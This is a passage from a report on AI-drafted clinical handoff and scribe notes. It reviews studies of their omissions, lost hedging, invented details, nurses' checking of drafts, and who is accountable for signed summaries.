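Three raters each scored 50 AI notes, giving 150 safety ratings for each type of problem. Raters put the risk to the patient at the second-worst level on the five-point scale in 13 ratings (8.7%) for missing information and 11 (7.3%) for faulty logic. The doctors' notes received no ratings that bad for either problem. Raters found invented facts in the AI notes only five times, and considered the risk mild at most.

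Faulty logic is hard to catch for a different reason than an omission. The facts in a note can all be correct while the connection between them is wrong. Suppose a note says that a patient started antibiotics because of a shadow on the chest X-ray. Both are in the chart, but the doctor ordered the antibiotics two hours before the X-ray, for an infected leg. A ward doctor who checks each fact will find no error, and may stop the antibiotics when a radiologist decides that the shadow is harmless.

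The doctors' notes had weaknesses too. One rating of a doctor's note was at the second-worst level for a gap in knowledge, compared with three ratings of AI notes. Even so, a search for hallucinations would miss the kinds of error that posed the most danger to patients in this test.

A comparison of two older models suggests which errors improve fastest, though its percentages can't be assumed to hold for current software. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5-turbo and its successor GPT-4 summarise the same 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. All the patients had gone home rather than to a ward. Two doctors in training checked each summary.

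| Summaries with at least one | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate statement | 36% | 10% |
| Invented statement | 64% | 42% |
| Relevant omission | 50% | 47% |

GPT-4 got far fewer facts wrong but left out relevant information almost as often. Its summaries were also about a third shorter, so they arguably made better use of their length. Still, a hospital that upgrades its model and stops seeing obvious errors should not assume that the omissions have stopped too.

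The most dangerous error that Williams and colleagues found was an invented fact, which complicates the view that such facts are mostly harmless. Privacy software had blacked out part of a note, and GPT-4 filled the gap with vertigo "likely due to a stroke", when the patient had a migraine. Such gaps caused 15 of the inventions and would be much rarer in a live chart. Two omissions could also have caused permanent harm. In one, the summary did not mention that staff had activated the hospital's emergency stroke response.

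In two summaries, GPT-4 presented an interim plan as the final one. One patient's chart contained a shift-change plan to follow up laboratory results and psychiatric advice, and a later decision that the patient was safe to go home. The summary gave the earlier plan as the outcome. That plan was correct when it was written, but the later decision had replaced it.

### Tests on shift and in blind comparison

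*Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* tested AI summaries in conditions closer to real work. Between February and April 2024, GPT-4 wrote summaries in the I-PASS format at a New York emergency department, and emergency clinicians rated them in surveys during their shifts. Across 50 cases, the median usefulness score was 4 out of 5. Safety concerns came up in three cases (6%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%, so the 6% is not good evidence of an improvement on the earlier New York results.

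The clinicians' comments are more informative than the percentage. Six mentioned that medications, laboratory results or other essential details were missing from the summary. Eight disagreed with how it described the patient's stability, vital signs or tests. A clinician who has just examined the patient can dispute the word "stable", but a ward doctor who has only the summary has no reason to. The study did not include the ward doctors' views, which it left to later research.

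More recently, doctors have preferred AI text to their colleagues'. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written "one-liners", single sentences saying who the patient is and why they have come. A one-liner usually opens the emergency doctor's note, and doctors also use it in handoffs. The researchers gave GPT-4o the patient's complaint from triage (the first assessment on arrival) and, as examples, three similar cases with one-liners written by doctors. They also let it choose among notes from the patient's last hospital stay.

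Twenty-one emergency physicians then compared the AI sentence with the treating doctor's, without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI sentence in 50 of 99 cases and the doctor's in 38, and called 11 a tie. The AI sentences averaged 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy, and the doctors' averaged 3.40.

Part of this advantage comes from the study's design. The reviewers judged both sentences against the same old notes that the model had used, so anything the treating doctor had learned by talking to the patient looked unsupported. Golchini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the measured advantage is probably an upper bound. Also, only one reviewer judged each case, and some reviewers were much stricter than others.

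One reviewer preferred a doctor's sentence because it mentioned unstable vital signs and "would prompt me to see the patient sooner". The model had received notes from an earlier admission and the triage complaint, but not the day's vital signs. In another case, the reviewer found something useful in each sentence that the other lacked. One left out that the patient had a known deep vein clot and was not taking a blood thinner for it.

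Before the researchers added the three examples, the model also sometimes described a long-standing condition as a new complaint or reported an old test result as if it came from the current visit. The examples made these errors much less common but did not eliminate them. An old normal result presented as current could lead the ward doctor to skip a test.

The two comparisons with doctors' notes are easier to reconcile than their headline results suggest. GPT-4o is a much stronger model than Llama-2 7B, which surely explains some of the difference, but the tasks also differed. For the one-liner, the model had to condense thousands of words about a patient's past, which software does quickly and busy doctors do badly. A handoff note has to explain what the emergency doctor thinks now, and some of that may not be in the chart.

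### Trials with live handoffs

None of the papers surveyed in *From Triage to Discharge* reported clinical use within an emergency department's own workflow. The closest trial of live handoffs covers those between ward doctors. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Structured Handoff Using Intelligent Framework for Transitions Trial*, which began in December 2025, about 90 hospital doctors hand over their patients after a run of at least five days. Half of them, chosen at random, have a button that drafts the handoff. They must review the draft and edit it as necessary before sharing it.

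The trial's main outcome is how many minutes doctors spend drafting. Ratings by the doctors who receive the handoffs are an exploratory measure, and the registered outcomes do not include errors or harm to patients. The trial was still recruiting in April 2026 and was planned to finish in July. Its results could show that the software saves time without showing whether information was lost.

According to the University of Pennsylvania, the model receives the latest progress note and the most recent specialist notes from the past 72 hours. Suppose a specialist wrote "do not restart this drug until I have seen her" on the first day of a five-day run, and nobody repeated it. The model would not receive that instruction, and the draft could include it only if the outgoing doctor remembered it and typed it in.

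Elsewhere in the hospital, staff who receive handoffs have begun to evaluate AI summaries. *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026) reports that nurses who reviewed 117 summaries of children's operations found that AI could make surgeons' notes clearer, but had questions about accuracy and timeliness. Clearer text helps nurses who would otherwise have to decode a surgeon's abbreviations, but it also removes awkward or puzzling wording that might lead them to ask the surgeon what a line means.

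### When "possible" becomes definite

Emergency doctors often admit patients before they know what is wrong, so many of the diagnoses they hand over are uncertain. If an AI summary shortens "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia", the ward doctor may treat pneumonia and stop looking for other causes. A reviewer who checks only that the summary lists the same diseases as the chart can miss this error.

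Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured how often this happens. They collected 1,200 hospital documents, mostly sections of discharge summaries and scan reports, with 9,184 phrases that express how sure the writer was about a finding. They sorted the phrases into five levels:

- definitely absent ("no evidence of")
- probable ("likely")
- possible ("cannot exclude")
- undecided ("unclear")
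- something to check for ("rule out")

The researchers then asked three language models to write a short handoff summary of each document for the next clinician. In a second round, they also told the models to use only information from the source and not to turn uncertain statements into definite ones. The arrows below show the change from the first round to the second.

| Model | Findings that appeared in the summary | Of these, level of certainty unchanged | Of these, stated as definite |
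|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% → 68% | 43% → 63% | 42% → 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% → 62% | 46% → 63% | 38% → 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53% → 59% | 44% → 56% | 38% → 29% |

Without the extra instructions, the Gemini model's summaries included 50 of every 100 findings, about 23 with the original level of certainty and 19 as definite statements. With the instructions, they included 62, of which 39 kept the original certainty and 15 became definite statements. Some of the missing findings are no loss, since a summary has to leave things out. The 15 stated as definite are worse, because the reader has no sign that anyone doubted them.

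The errors also ran mostly in one direction, with the models making a finding sound less certain than the source in only about 2% of cases. Careless wording would probably produce errors in both directions, so Du and colleagues interpret the pattern as a systematic bias toward certainty, perhaps because the models learned from simplified text in which writers had already removed the hedges.

The models can evidently recognise doubt when asked about it. Given a short passage and a finding, Gemini identified the right level of certainty 78% of the time. It did worse when it had to shorten a text and certainty was one of many things to preserve. A separate step that compares each finding in the summary with its source might therefore help, although Du and colleagues did not test one. The handoff summaries scored between 82% and 86% on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, so the problem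 would be hard to detect from those scores.

Several features of the benchmark make its exact figures uncertain. Software found and labelled the phrases by fixed rules, and two of the researchers judged 82% of a sample of its extractions correct. More than a third of the phrases were denials such as "no pneumonia". The published rates combine these with real expressions of doubt, so we cannot tell from them how often the word "possible" survives. More capable models than the three tested were also available, and they may do better.

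The benchmark also did not measure how often doctors drop their colleagues' hedges. That rate is probably well above zero, since "query heart attack" can become "the heart attack in bed six" when doctors repeat it. The benchmark therefore shows that these models drop a good deal of expressed doubt and that asking them not to only partly fixes the problem, but it does not show that they drop more than a tired doctor would.

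### How a named diagnosis steers the next doctor

Losing the word "possible" matters if doctors rely on the diagnosis they are given instead of working it out for themselves. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) found signs that they do. The study covered 108,019 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments by patients with a known history of heart failure who arrived short of breath.

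Worsening heart failure is an obvious explanation for the breathlessness, but it can also be caused by a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill. Before the doctor sees the patient, a triage nurse types a brief reason for the visit. This reason mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits and was more general in the rest, such as "shortness of breath". Ly and colleagues compared patients of the same doctor and adjusted for recorded differences such as age, earlier clots and the severity of the heart failure.

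| | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Doctor ordered a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

About the same share of both groups turned out to have a clot within 30 days, so the nurse's words were not a sign of lower risk. Doctors apparently still tested a third less often because of those words, and some patients were diagnosed later as a result.

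This resembles a natural experiment, in which circumstances sort people into groups almost as a researcher would, but nurses did not assign the words at random. A nurse may have noticed swollen legs that the database does not record. A patient who told the nurse "it's my heart failure again" probably told the doctor the same thing, so the doctor may have followed the patient's account rather than the nurse's label. Ly and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

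Some of the numbers are also small. Before adjustment, doctors in the emergency department diagnosed a clot in only about two of the roughly 4,400 visits with the heart failure label, compared with the ten or eleven expected at the other group's rate. The difference in testing is much more certain because it is based on hundreds of patients. The researchers do not know whether the delays harmed anyone, and they expect anchoring to explain only a small part of late diagnoses.

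Together, the two studies suggest how an AI note could cause harm even if it contains no false facts. In a hypothetical case, an emergency doctor admits a breathless man and writes in his chart: "Likely heart failure, cannot exclude a clot in the lung. Scan if no better by morning." The AI note reads: "Shortness of breath due to heart failure. Started on diuretics." The ward doctor gives the man more diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) and does not order the scan.

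Nobody has tested that whole sequence. Du and colleagues measured the wording of summaries but not what clinicians did with them, and Ly and colleagues studied a few words from a nurse rather than a doctor's note. An AI note could have a weaker effect, since a full note gives the reader more information, or a stronger one, since the ward doctor will take it for an emergency physician's conclusion. Ly and colleagues suggest presenting doctors with symptoms rather than diagnoses. For this patient, the note would then begin "short of breath, cause not yet established".

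### Who can explain the note

If the emergency doctor had written the note herself, she would have chosen the words "due to". When the clot was found, the hospital could have asked why she had sounded so sure, and she could have defended the wording or admitted that it was careless. With the AI note, she can explain what she thought and prove it from the chart, but she cannot explain why the note differs, because she did not compose its reasoning. She can account only for her decision to leave the sentence in.

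She is still accountable for that, because she knew about the doubt and was the person best placed to restore it. But she may not notice that it is missing, since the sentence names the diagnosis she thinks most likely.

The ward doctor reads "due to heart failure" as a colleague's judgement, although no colleague made it in those terms. He could phone the emergency doctor, who would tell him about the clot at once, but the sentence sounds settled, so he sees no reason to call. Asking the software to explain the sentence isn't useful either, because a language model generates a new explanation from the text it receives, and that explanation may have nothing to do with how the sentence was produced.

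He can examine the man and order the scan himself, a protection that a night nurse with eight new patients may lack. This makes him accountable for his own assessment. But it may protect the patient only to a limited extent, since the emergency doctors in the veterans' records also examined their patients and still tested less when the label mentioned heart failure.

Ratings of finished notes cannot show how well the emergency doctor would check a draft. The three New York raters had the record in front of them and were looking for faults. They scored usefulness as if a doctor would edit the note and safety as if nobody would, so neither score measured how much editing doctors actually do. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, came closer by having doctors in South Korea work from AI drafts of discharge notes.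 The edited notes were more complete and correct than notes that doctors wrote unaided, and the median writing time fell from 69.5 seconds to 32. But half a minute leaves little time to reopen a chart and look for omissions in the draft.

Ratings provide even less information about what the ward doctor does. A score of 4 out of 5 for completeness doesn't show whether a doctor reading the note would have ordered the scan or made a phone call. Researchers could test this by giving ward doctors the same case with "due to heart failure" in one version and "likely heart failure, cannot exclude a clot" in the other, then comparing the tests they order. Du and colleagues plan a study of this kind. To learn about the emergency doctor's part, a hospital would also have to keep each AI draft with the version she signed, to check whether she had ever changed "due to" back to "possible".

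## AI-drafted shift reports on hospital wards

In October 2024, three hospitals run by Taipei Medical University in Taiwan began giving their nurses AI drafts of shift reports. The hospitals' software logs each draft with the version the nurse approves, and comparing the two could show how well nurses check the drafts. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, analysed the logs of about 327,000 reports from the first three months.

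A ward nurse is well placed to check a draft because she has looked after the same five to seven patients for a whole shift and knows things about them that nobody has written down. But she has to check a draft for each of them at the end of the shift, when she is tired and wants to go home.

### From the patient list to "Confirm"

Before the change, nurses gathered information from several record systems and typed it under the headings of a standard format called ISBAR (identify, situation, background, assessment, recommendation). The new procedure has five steps:

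1. The nurse clicks a handover button beside the patient's name.
2. The hospital's software collects data from nine record systems, including those for the laboratory, radiology, the operating room and the blood bank.
3. It sends the data to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro without the patient's name, and with a separate instruction for each section of the report.
4. It assembles the model's answers into a draft.
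5. The nurse reads the draft, edits it and clicks "Confirm".

Most instructions cover records from a fixed period. For example, the model receives laboratory results from the past 48 hours but radiology reports from only the past 24. If there are no radiology reports from those 24 hours, it writes "No radiology reports available."

In the invented case, a patient has fallen while taking a blood thinner, and at 22:45 her brain scan is finished but unread. The radiology section of the shift report would have no scan report to summarise. The section for pending tests lists upcoming ones, so it might leave out a scan that has already taken place. The shift report has no section for medications, so the doctor's instruction to hold the blood thinner would reach the night nurse only if Ben typed it in.

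The developers were unwilling to leave one problem to nurses. In early tests, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. Chen and colleagues tightened the instructions and required nurses to check every draft, but considered the remaining risk unacceptable. They stopped using the model for vital signs and had the software display the recorded values directly, which could prevent all the invented temperatures, including those nurses might have missed.

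### How much time the drafts saved

Chen and colleagues measured the time from the nurse's first click to "Confirm". The ranges below show the lowest and highest averages across shifts and months.

| Hospital | Minutes per patient, September 2024 | Minutes per patient, October to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Taipei Medical University Hospital | 3.45–4.32 | 2.13–2.54 |
| Wan Fang Hospital | 3.70–4.26 | 1.17–1.78 |
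| Shuang Ho Hospital | 3.67–4.09 | 1.74–2.11 |

Reports clearly became quicker, but the size of the reduction is less certain. The plain averages fell by about two minutes, while the researchers estimated a reduction of 63 seconds using a statistical model that adjusts for hospital and shift. The mix of hospitals and shifts hardly changed between the two periods, so the adjustment should not have halved the result. The comparison also uses only one month of earlier data. The recorded times include interruptions when nurses answered a patient or a relative, and the researchers excluded any report that took more than 20 minutes.

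Their estimate of 474 to 981 nursing hours saved each month is probably too low. They multiplied the time saved per report by the number of patients, about 22,000 a month, but nurses completed almost five times that many reports.

For accountability, the time nurses spent checking matters more than the time they saved, but the published figures are not a reliable measure of checking time. Chen and colleagues divide the total time into the model's writing time and the nurse's review time. In all 27 combinations of hospital, shift and month, the reported review time is about 6.7 times the writing time, whether the model needed 9 seconds or almost 20. Nurses' actual review times would not track the model's writing time so closely, so someone probably split the total by a fixed ratio instead of timing each step.

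The average total times ranged from 1.17 to 2.54 minutes and included the wait for the model, so nurses' average review times were shorter than that. On Wan Fang's overnight shift in October, the average total was 1.17 minutes, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.86. A standard deviation larger than the average usually means that a few reports took very long, so the typical report probably took under a minute.

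A nurse can read a short report in a minute, but she can't compare it with nine record systems, so she mostly has to check it against her memory of the shift. The old method was slow partly because she had to open those systems herself, but while doing that she may have come across things she wasn't looking for, such as a new result or a specialist's comment.

The incoming nurse may still catch some of what the outgoing nurse misses. Nurses at these hospitals used to spend about an hour of each shift on handoffs, roughly half of it writing and the rest going through the patients with the incoming nurse. The new software changed the writing, but nobody measured whether the conversation also became shorter or whether the incoming nurse asked different questions.

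### What a revision rate measures

Nurses changed between 51% and 86% of the drafts before confirming them, depending on the hospital, shift and month. Only this broad range is reliable. At Shuang Ho, each of the three shifts has the same number of revised drafts in October as in November, although the number of reports differs, so somebody probably copied a column by mistake.

The range rules out the worst possibility, that nearly all nurses click "Confirm" without reading. But a corrected comma and a rewritten report each count as one revision. A nurse who adds that a patient is frightened of needles has also revised the draft, even though the model made no mistake. Chen and colleagues did not sort the edits by type or ask nurses why they made them.

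More importantly, a revision rate says nothing about the errors that nurses missed. In this invented example, two wards have the same rate:

| Out of 100 drafts | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error | 40 | 40 |
| Drafts in which the nurse corrects it | 40 | 10 |
| Other drafts the nurse edits | 35 | 65 |
| Revision rate | 75% | 75% |
| Serious errors that reach the next shift | 0 | 30 |

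Nurses on ward B are improving the wording. A manager who saw only the revision rates would think both wards were checking equally well.

A change in the rate would be just as ambiguous. If it fell from 80% to 60%, the model might have improved, or nurses might have begun to trust it too much.

Chen and colleagues plan to compare the drafts with the confirmed reports. This would show what nurses correct, but not the errors that remain in both versions. To find those, someone would have to check a sample of confirmed reports against the patients' charts, and even that would miss a doctor's spoken instruction that nobody wrote down. The study also did not measure harm to patients, so it cannot show whether the shift reports became safer or more dangerous.

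### Recommendations and the blank field

In the old report, the recommendations field started blank. After completing the other sections, the nurse decided what the next shift most needed to do and wrote it there. The model now drafts this field too. Its instruction is to write "comprehensive nursing care recommendations" in bullet points, including priority interventions, monitoring and preventive measures.

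This conflicts with another rule in every instruction, that the model must use only the information provided and avoid inferences. The model has to infer the recommendation unless a doctor or specialist has already written it in the record.

For the patient who fell, the model might generate recommendations to check her alertness regularly, take precautions against another fall, and watch for signs of bleeding. These are all sensible, and a tired nurse could easily approve them, but they leave out that Carla should withhold the blood thinner. A blank field would have made Ben think about what Carla needed to know, whereas now he only has to decide whether anything in the draft is wrong.

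The new report still has one blank field, labelled "Others", where Ben could add the instruction. But he would have to remember it without a prompt, after reading a list that already looks complete.

When nurses wrote the recommendations, a hospital could ask the author why she had put one task first and left another out. Now the nurse is accountable for approving the list, and the nursing specialists and programmers who designed the report are accountable for having a model draft it. If an incoming nurse follows a bad recommendation, an inquiry that interviews only the nurse who clicked "Confirm" would miss the designers' decision to use a model.

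### Reports without nurses' names

The logs that Chen and colleagues analysed did not identify individual nurses, so the researchers could not see how checking varied from one nurse to another. Researchers often remove identities to protect staff, and the hospitals' own systems may well record who confirmed each report.

Suppose eight of the ten nurses on a ward revise every draft, the other two never do, and all ten have the same number of patients. The revision rate is then 80%, and those two nurses hand off all their patients, a fifth of the ward, with unedited drafts. The rate would also be 80% if every nurse revised four drafts in five, but the remedy would be different. A manager should talk to the two nurses in the first case, and in the second might look at which patients' drafts nurses leave unedited.

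The hospitals also routinely audit patient records, which Chen and colleagues describe as a source of organisational accountability. Auditors could find the two nurses if they had the nurses' names and both the draft and confirmed versions of their reports.

### HCA's Nurse Handoff tool

HCA Healthcare, the largest for-profit hospital chain in the United States, has about 190 hospitals. Its nurses hand off patients about 22 million times a year, according to Justice's article for the American Medical Association, *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care*. HCA and Google Cloud spent 2024 developing Nurse Handoff, an app to summarise the patient's record for each handoff.

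Most of HCA's handoffs still took place without the app in the spring of 2026. It was live in eight hospitals in late 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *How AI is already playing a role* (2025). By May 2026 it was in 12, and HCA's chief transformation officer, Michael Schlosser, said in *AI at Scale* (2026), an interview for the health policy organisation KFF, that a wider rollout would probably begin that summer.

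The app gives nurses a summary of the patient's stay, a timeline of important events, and recent assessments, test results and scans. HCA Healthcare's *Industry-Leading Innovation Produces Industry-Leading Outcomes* (2026) describes it as meant to support the spoken report at the patient's bedside. The incoming nurse can therefore still see the patient and question a colleague. Google's *Can AI save nurses millions of hours of paperwork?* describes an early version that showed the record on one side of the screen and the AI text, with citations, on the other. This makes unsupported statements easier to find, but the citations can't lead nurses to facts the AI left out.

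HCA's Schlosser told KFF that reports of safety events related to handoffs had fallen 80%, and added that many of these events were near misses. HCA also cites a 2025 study with an 83% reduction and a 95% rating for qualities such as factuality and coverage. It gives no number of events, comparison group or method for either figure.

Even if the counts are right, they measure only what staff noticed and chose to report. A nurse who never learns that the summary left out a drug instruction can't report the omission. The app also has a button for flagging errors and omissions, and a nurse who presses it may see no need to file a safety report as well, which could lower the count without preventing any errors.

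An 80% reduction would be far larger than anything the I-PASS studies found. Some of it may be real, since the app could well help nurses who had been working from handwritten notes. But HCA would need to publish the underlying data before another hospital could rely on the figure.

The error button is also HCA's main way of monitoring the app after release. Schlosser told KFF that simple accuracy scores don't work for language models as they do for older prediction software, so the company has to rely on people. This can work well for false statements, but catching an omission depends on a nurse who already knows the missing fact, usually the outgoing one. If she presses the button, HCA can correct the app for everyone, but if she doesn't, the company may assume the summary was good.

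### Automatic summaries in Duke's intensive care unit

At Duke University Hospital, the outgoing doctor may have a smaller role. DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, built a tool for the 15 senior doctors who take turns running the cardiothoracic intensive care unit, where patients recover from operations such as heart and lung transplants. At the end of a shift, the software collects the doctors' notes, writes a summary for each patient and sends it to the incoming doctor by email or Microsoft Teams. DIHI describes no step in which the outgoing doctor approves the summary.

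If the tool works that way in practice, nobody who knows the patient checks the summary before the incoming doctor reads it. The outgoing doctor is still accountable for the notes but has not signed the summary. If the incoming doctor phones to ask about a strange line in it, the outgoing doctor may be hearing about that line for the first time.

The tool does have a better chance than the Taiwanese one of including the reasons for a decision, because it draws on the sections of the notes where doctors set out their assessment and plan. DIHI also expects doctors to write better notes once they know a colleague's summary will depend on them.

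Two critical care doctors and two medical students tested the summaries. DIHI reports 8,924 validated outputs, of which 98.4% passed manual checks of their facts. The 8,924 outputs come from 388 summaries (97 cases, each run four times), each judged on 23 measures. If the 98.4% applies to all the measures, about 143 judgements failed. Those failures could all be in a handful of summaries, or more than a third of the summaries could contain one each. An incoming doctor would want to know which, because doctors read whole summaries.

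Doctors did not like receiving the summaries through Teams, and the institute has been looking for other ways to deliver them, including through the hospital's record system. It has also funded a version for nurses.

Hagland reports that nurses at Children's Health in Dallas rated AI summaries of children's operations above the surgeons' own on seven of nine qualities, though they had doubts about whether the AI summaries were accurate and up to date. A nurse can tell whether a summary is clear by reading it, but to find out whether it is current she has to check the record or ask the surgeon.

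### When the generated report replaces the conversation

At University of Michigan Health-Sparrow, a hospital in Lansing, a computer-generated report replaced the spoken one, and the outgoing and incoming nurses do not speak to each other. *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024) describes the software, which takes sections from the patient's chart and highlights certain data for the next nurse.

Jeff Breslin had worked there for 29 years and moved between wards as needed. He once received a report that omitted a drug a colleague had recorded in an unusual part of the patient's chart. Breslin knew that patients with the same condition normally received certain drugs, so he searched the notes until he found the entry. Otherwise, he told Hwang, "I could have given a dose that could have been harmful".

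His experience prevented the error, because he knew what usually belonged in the report and noticed the gap. A new graduate might have trusted the report. Experience would have helped less with an unusual instruction for one patient, since nothing about the illness would suggest it.

If he had given the dose, he would have signed for it. The colleague had put the record in the wrong place. The hospital had chosen software that did not search there and had ended the conversation in which he could have asked. Of the three, only the hospital could have changed the procedure for everyone.

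This case is better evidence about the loss of conversation than about language models. The hospital's record system comes from Epic, which advertises generative AI for handoff summaries, but Hwang's description would also fit software that only copies chosen sections. A language model that read the whole chart might have found the drug.

Breslin's claim that a nurse talking to another nurse would not miss important facts is too confident, given how often the Chicago interns failed to get the most important point across. But in a conversation, the nurses have a chance to correct an omission, especially if the incoming nurse restates the plan. The nurses at Sparrow were campaigning to bring back spoken reports, in person or by telephone.

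### What nurses say in surveys

Breslin is also a vice president of National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States. The union surveyed its members between January and March 2024 and received more than 2,300 responses. About 12% said that a computer generated their handoffs with the help of AI. Of the nurses whose employers used automated handoffs, 48% said the reports did not match their own assessment.

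These percentages imply that roughly 280 nurses had automated handoffs and 130 of them saw mismatches. The union did not choose respondents at random, so members unhappy with the technology may have been more likely to reply. A mismatch could be an infection missing from the report or a disagreement about how sick someone looked, and a nurse could have seen it once or every day. Nurses may also have counted older software that uses no language model. The survey is good evidence that some nurses were finding discrepancies in early 2024, but it doesn't measure how often reports were wrong, and the tools have changed considerably since then.

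The union is more hostile to AI than most American unions, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*. It wants hospitals to hire more nurses, and its leaders say employers use AI to justify understaffing, so bad results from the software help its campaign.

Employers and software companies have interests on the other side. Schlosser told KFF that Nurse Handoff brings HCA little direct financial return and that its immediate purpose is patient safety. But Fierce Healthcare reported that when HCA's finance chief described the project to investors, he emphasised how long two nurses overlap at a shift change. A hospital pays both nurses during the overlap, which is also the only time one can question the other face to face. A hospital that used the software to shorten it could save money but lose that safeguard.

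Companies that sell electronic health record systems now offer similar features to hospitals that could not build their own. Hughes (2026) reported in *Oracle targets nurses with latest AI tool* that Oracle's AI agent can generate nursing summaries for nurses in the United States. The savings that these companies and their customers publicise are mostly in time. For example, McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* reports that an AI care plan developed with Epic cut the time nurses at Mercy Health spent on end-of-shift notes by 83%.

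*Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* (2026), a newer and broader survey from the website Nurse.org, did not ask about handoffs. It found that 25% of nurses, and 15% of those in intensive care, had used AI at work in the past 30 days. Among nurses with AI in their workplace, 60% said their employer had not trained them adequately. Among nurses who used AI, 53% trusted it to support safe care, compared with 12% of those who did not. Users may have seen that the tools work, become used to them, or been more willing to try them in the first place.

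Training matters for accountability because hospitals rely on nurses to find the software's mistakes. A nurse who hasn't learned that summaries tend to leave things out is likely to look for false statements instead. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) says that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for errors. The report was written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and is not fully independent confirmation because it bases this claim partly on the union's survey.

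Black Book Research's *Nurses Week Report* (2026), a survey of 118 nurse managers, found that they were open to AI documentation as long as it did not shift legal or audit risk to bedside nurses.

### Software that listens to the handoff

An AI system could also check a handover conversation between nurses instead of writing a report for them. *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts* (Conway, Hada and colleagues, 2026) tested an early step towards this. The software would listen while two nurses talk, compare what they say with a checklist, and point out anything they haven't covered before the incoming nurse takes responsibility. The outgoing nurse would still have to explain the patient's situation, and the incoming nurse could still ask questions.

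Two experienced nurses labelled 203 invented handoffs by hand. The researchers then asked language models to identify which checklist items the speakers had mentioned, such as allergies, pending tests and high-risk medicines. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, where missed items and false detections both lower the score.

The model scored only 0.41 at finding vague or uncertain statements, such as "he looks fine now". The two nurses hardly agreed on which statements were uncertain, so this task may not have a clear right answer. The model scored 0.84 at finding only explicit admissions of ignorance, such as "I don't know his allergies", though that score is imprecise because there were few examples.

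Nobody has yet tested these models on real handoffs, where nurses interrupt each other and alarms go off. A checklist can also miss incomplete information. If Ben forgot to mention the blood thinner, the software might remind him that he and Carla had not discussed high-risk medicines. But if he said "she's on a blood thinner, tonight's dose not given", it would probably mark the item as covered, and Carla would still have to ask why the dose wasn't given.

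## AI scribe notes and the clinician's signature

After a clinic visit, the handoff usually happens days or months later, when a specialist, an emergency physician or another family doctor opens the note and uses it to continue the patient's care. By then the doctor who saw the patient may be hard to reach and may have seen hundreds of others. If an AI scribe drafted the note, the reader depends on that doctor having checked it before signing.

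The usual answer to worries about AI scribes is that a clinician signs every note. According to Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, a scribe that summarises a consultation does not count as a medical device in Great Britain, on the grounds that a clinician reviews the summary. But the signature protects patients only if the drafts contain few serious errors or the signers catch most of them.

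### Three scribes and 142 consultations

Fox and colleagues gave the same 142 consultations to three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. British clinicians talked to actors in 57 of the consultations, another 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40, so no real patients took part. Scribe A produced two versions of almost every note, bringing the total to 565 notes.

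The researchers used AI models to look for errors. Claude Opus 5 went through each note 12 times. In 11 passes, it looked for one known kind of error at a time, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact, and in the other it looked for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue.

Two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, then challenged each possible error. They read the full transcript and note, with instructions to reject the error if they could defend doing so. When they disagreed, a third model decided. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. Different passes often found the same mistake, so the researchers estimate there were about 265 distinct errors.

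Some of these errors would be less likely in a real clinic. The scribes had no patient record, and when they could not get a name from the audio, they sometimes inserted a false one. One note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. A scribe connected to the clinic's records would already have the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. Excluding the false identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a verified error to 24.8%.

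A patient record would not have prevented many of the other errors. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is an early treatment for a heart attack, so the next doctor might withhold it. In another consultation, the patient still had to arrange a heart tracing with reception, but scribe C recorded it as done that day. A colleague who reads that note may look for a result that doesn't exist, or assume somebody has already seen it and found it normal.

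Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI output and benefits commercially from findings of worrying error rates. The team did not use any Composo product to measure the errors, and it has published its findings, instructions and code. It withheld the notes because of the scribe companies' terms of service, so outsiders can repeat the method but cannot recheck each product's results.

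In a small sample, Fox, a physician, upheld 20 of 21 verified findings without knowing which items the models had accepted. An outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But the samples also included 13 possible errors that the models had rejected, and the clinicians judged all of them real. Either the models were rejecting real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible mistake.

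### Physical examinations by telephone

In ten of the consultations, the transcript shows that nobody examined the patient, yet scribes B and C wrote up examination findings. Fox and colleagues counted 42 such findings, or about 13 distinct errors. In one telephone call, the clinician says they would normally examine the patient at this point but cannot, and scribe C's note still has a physical examination section that describes the rash.

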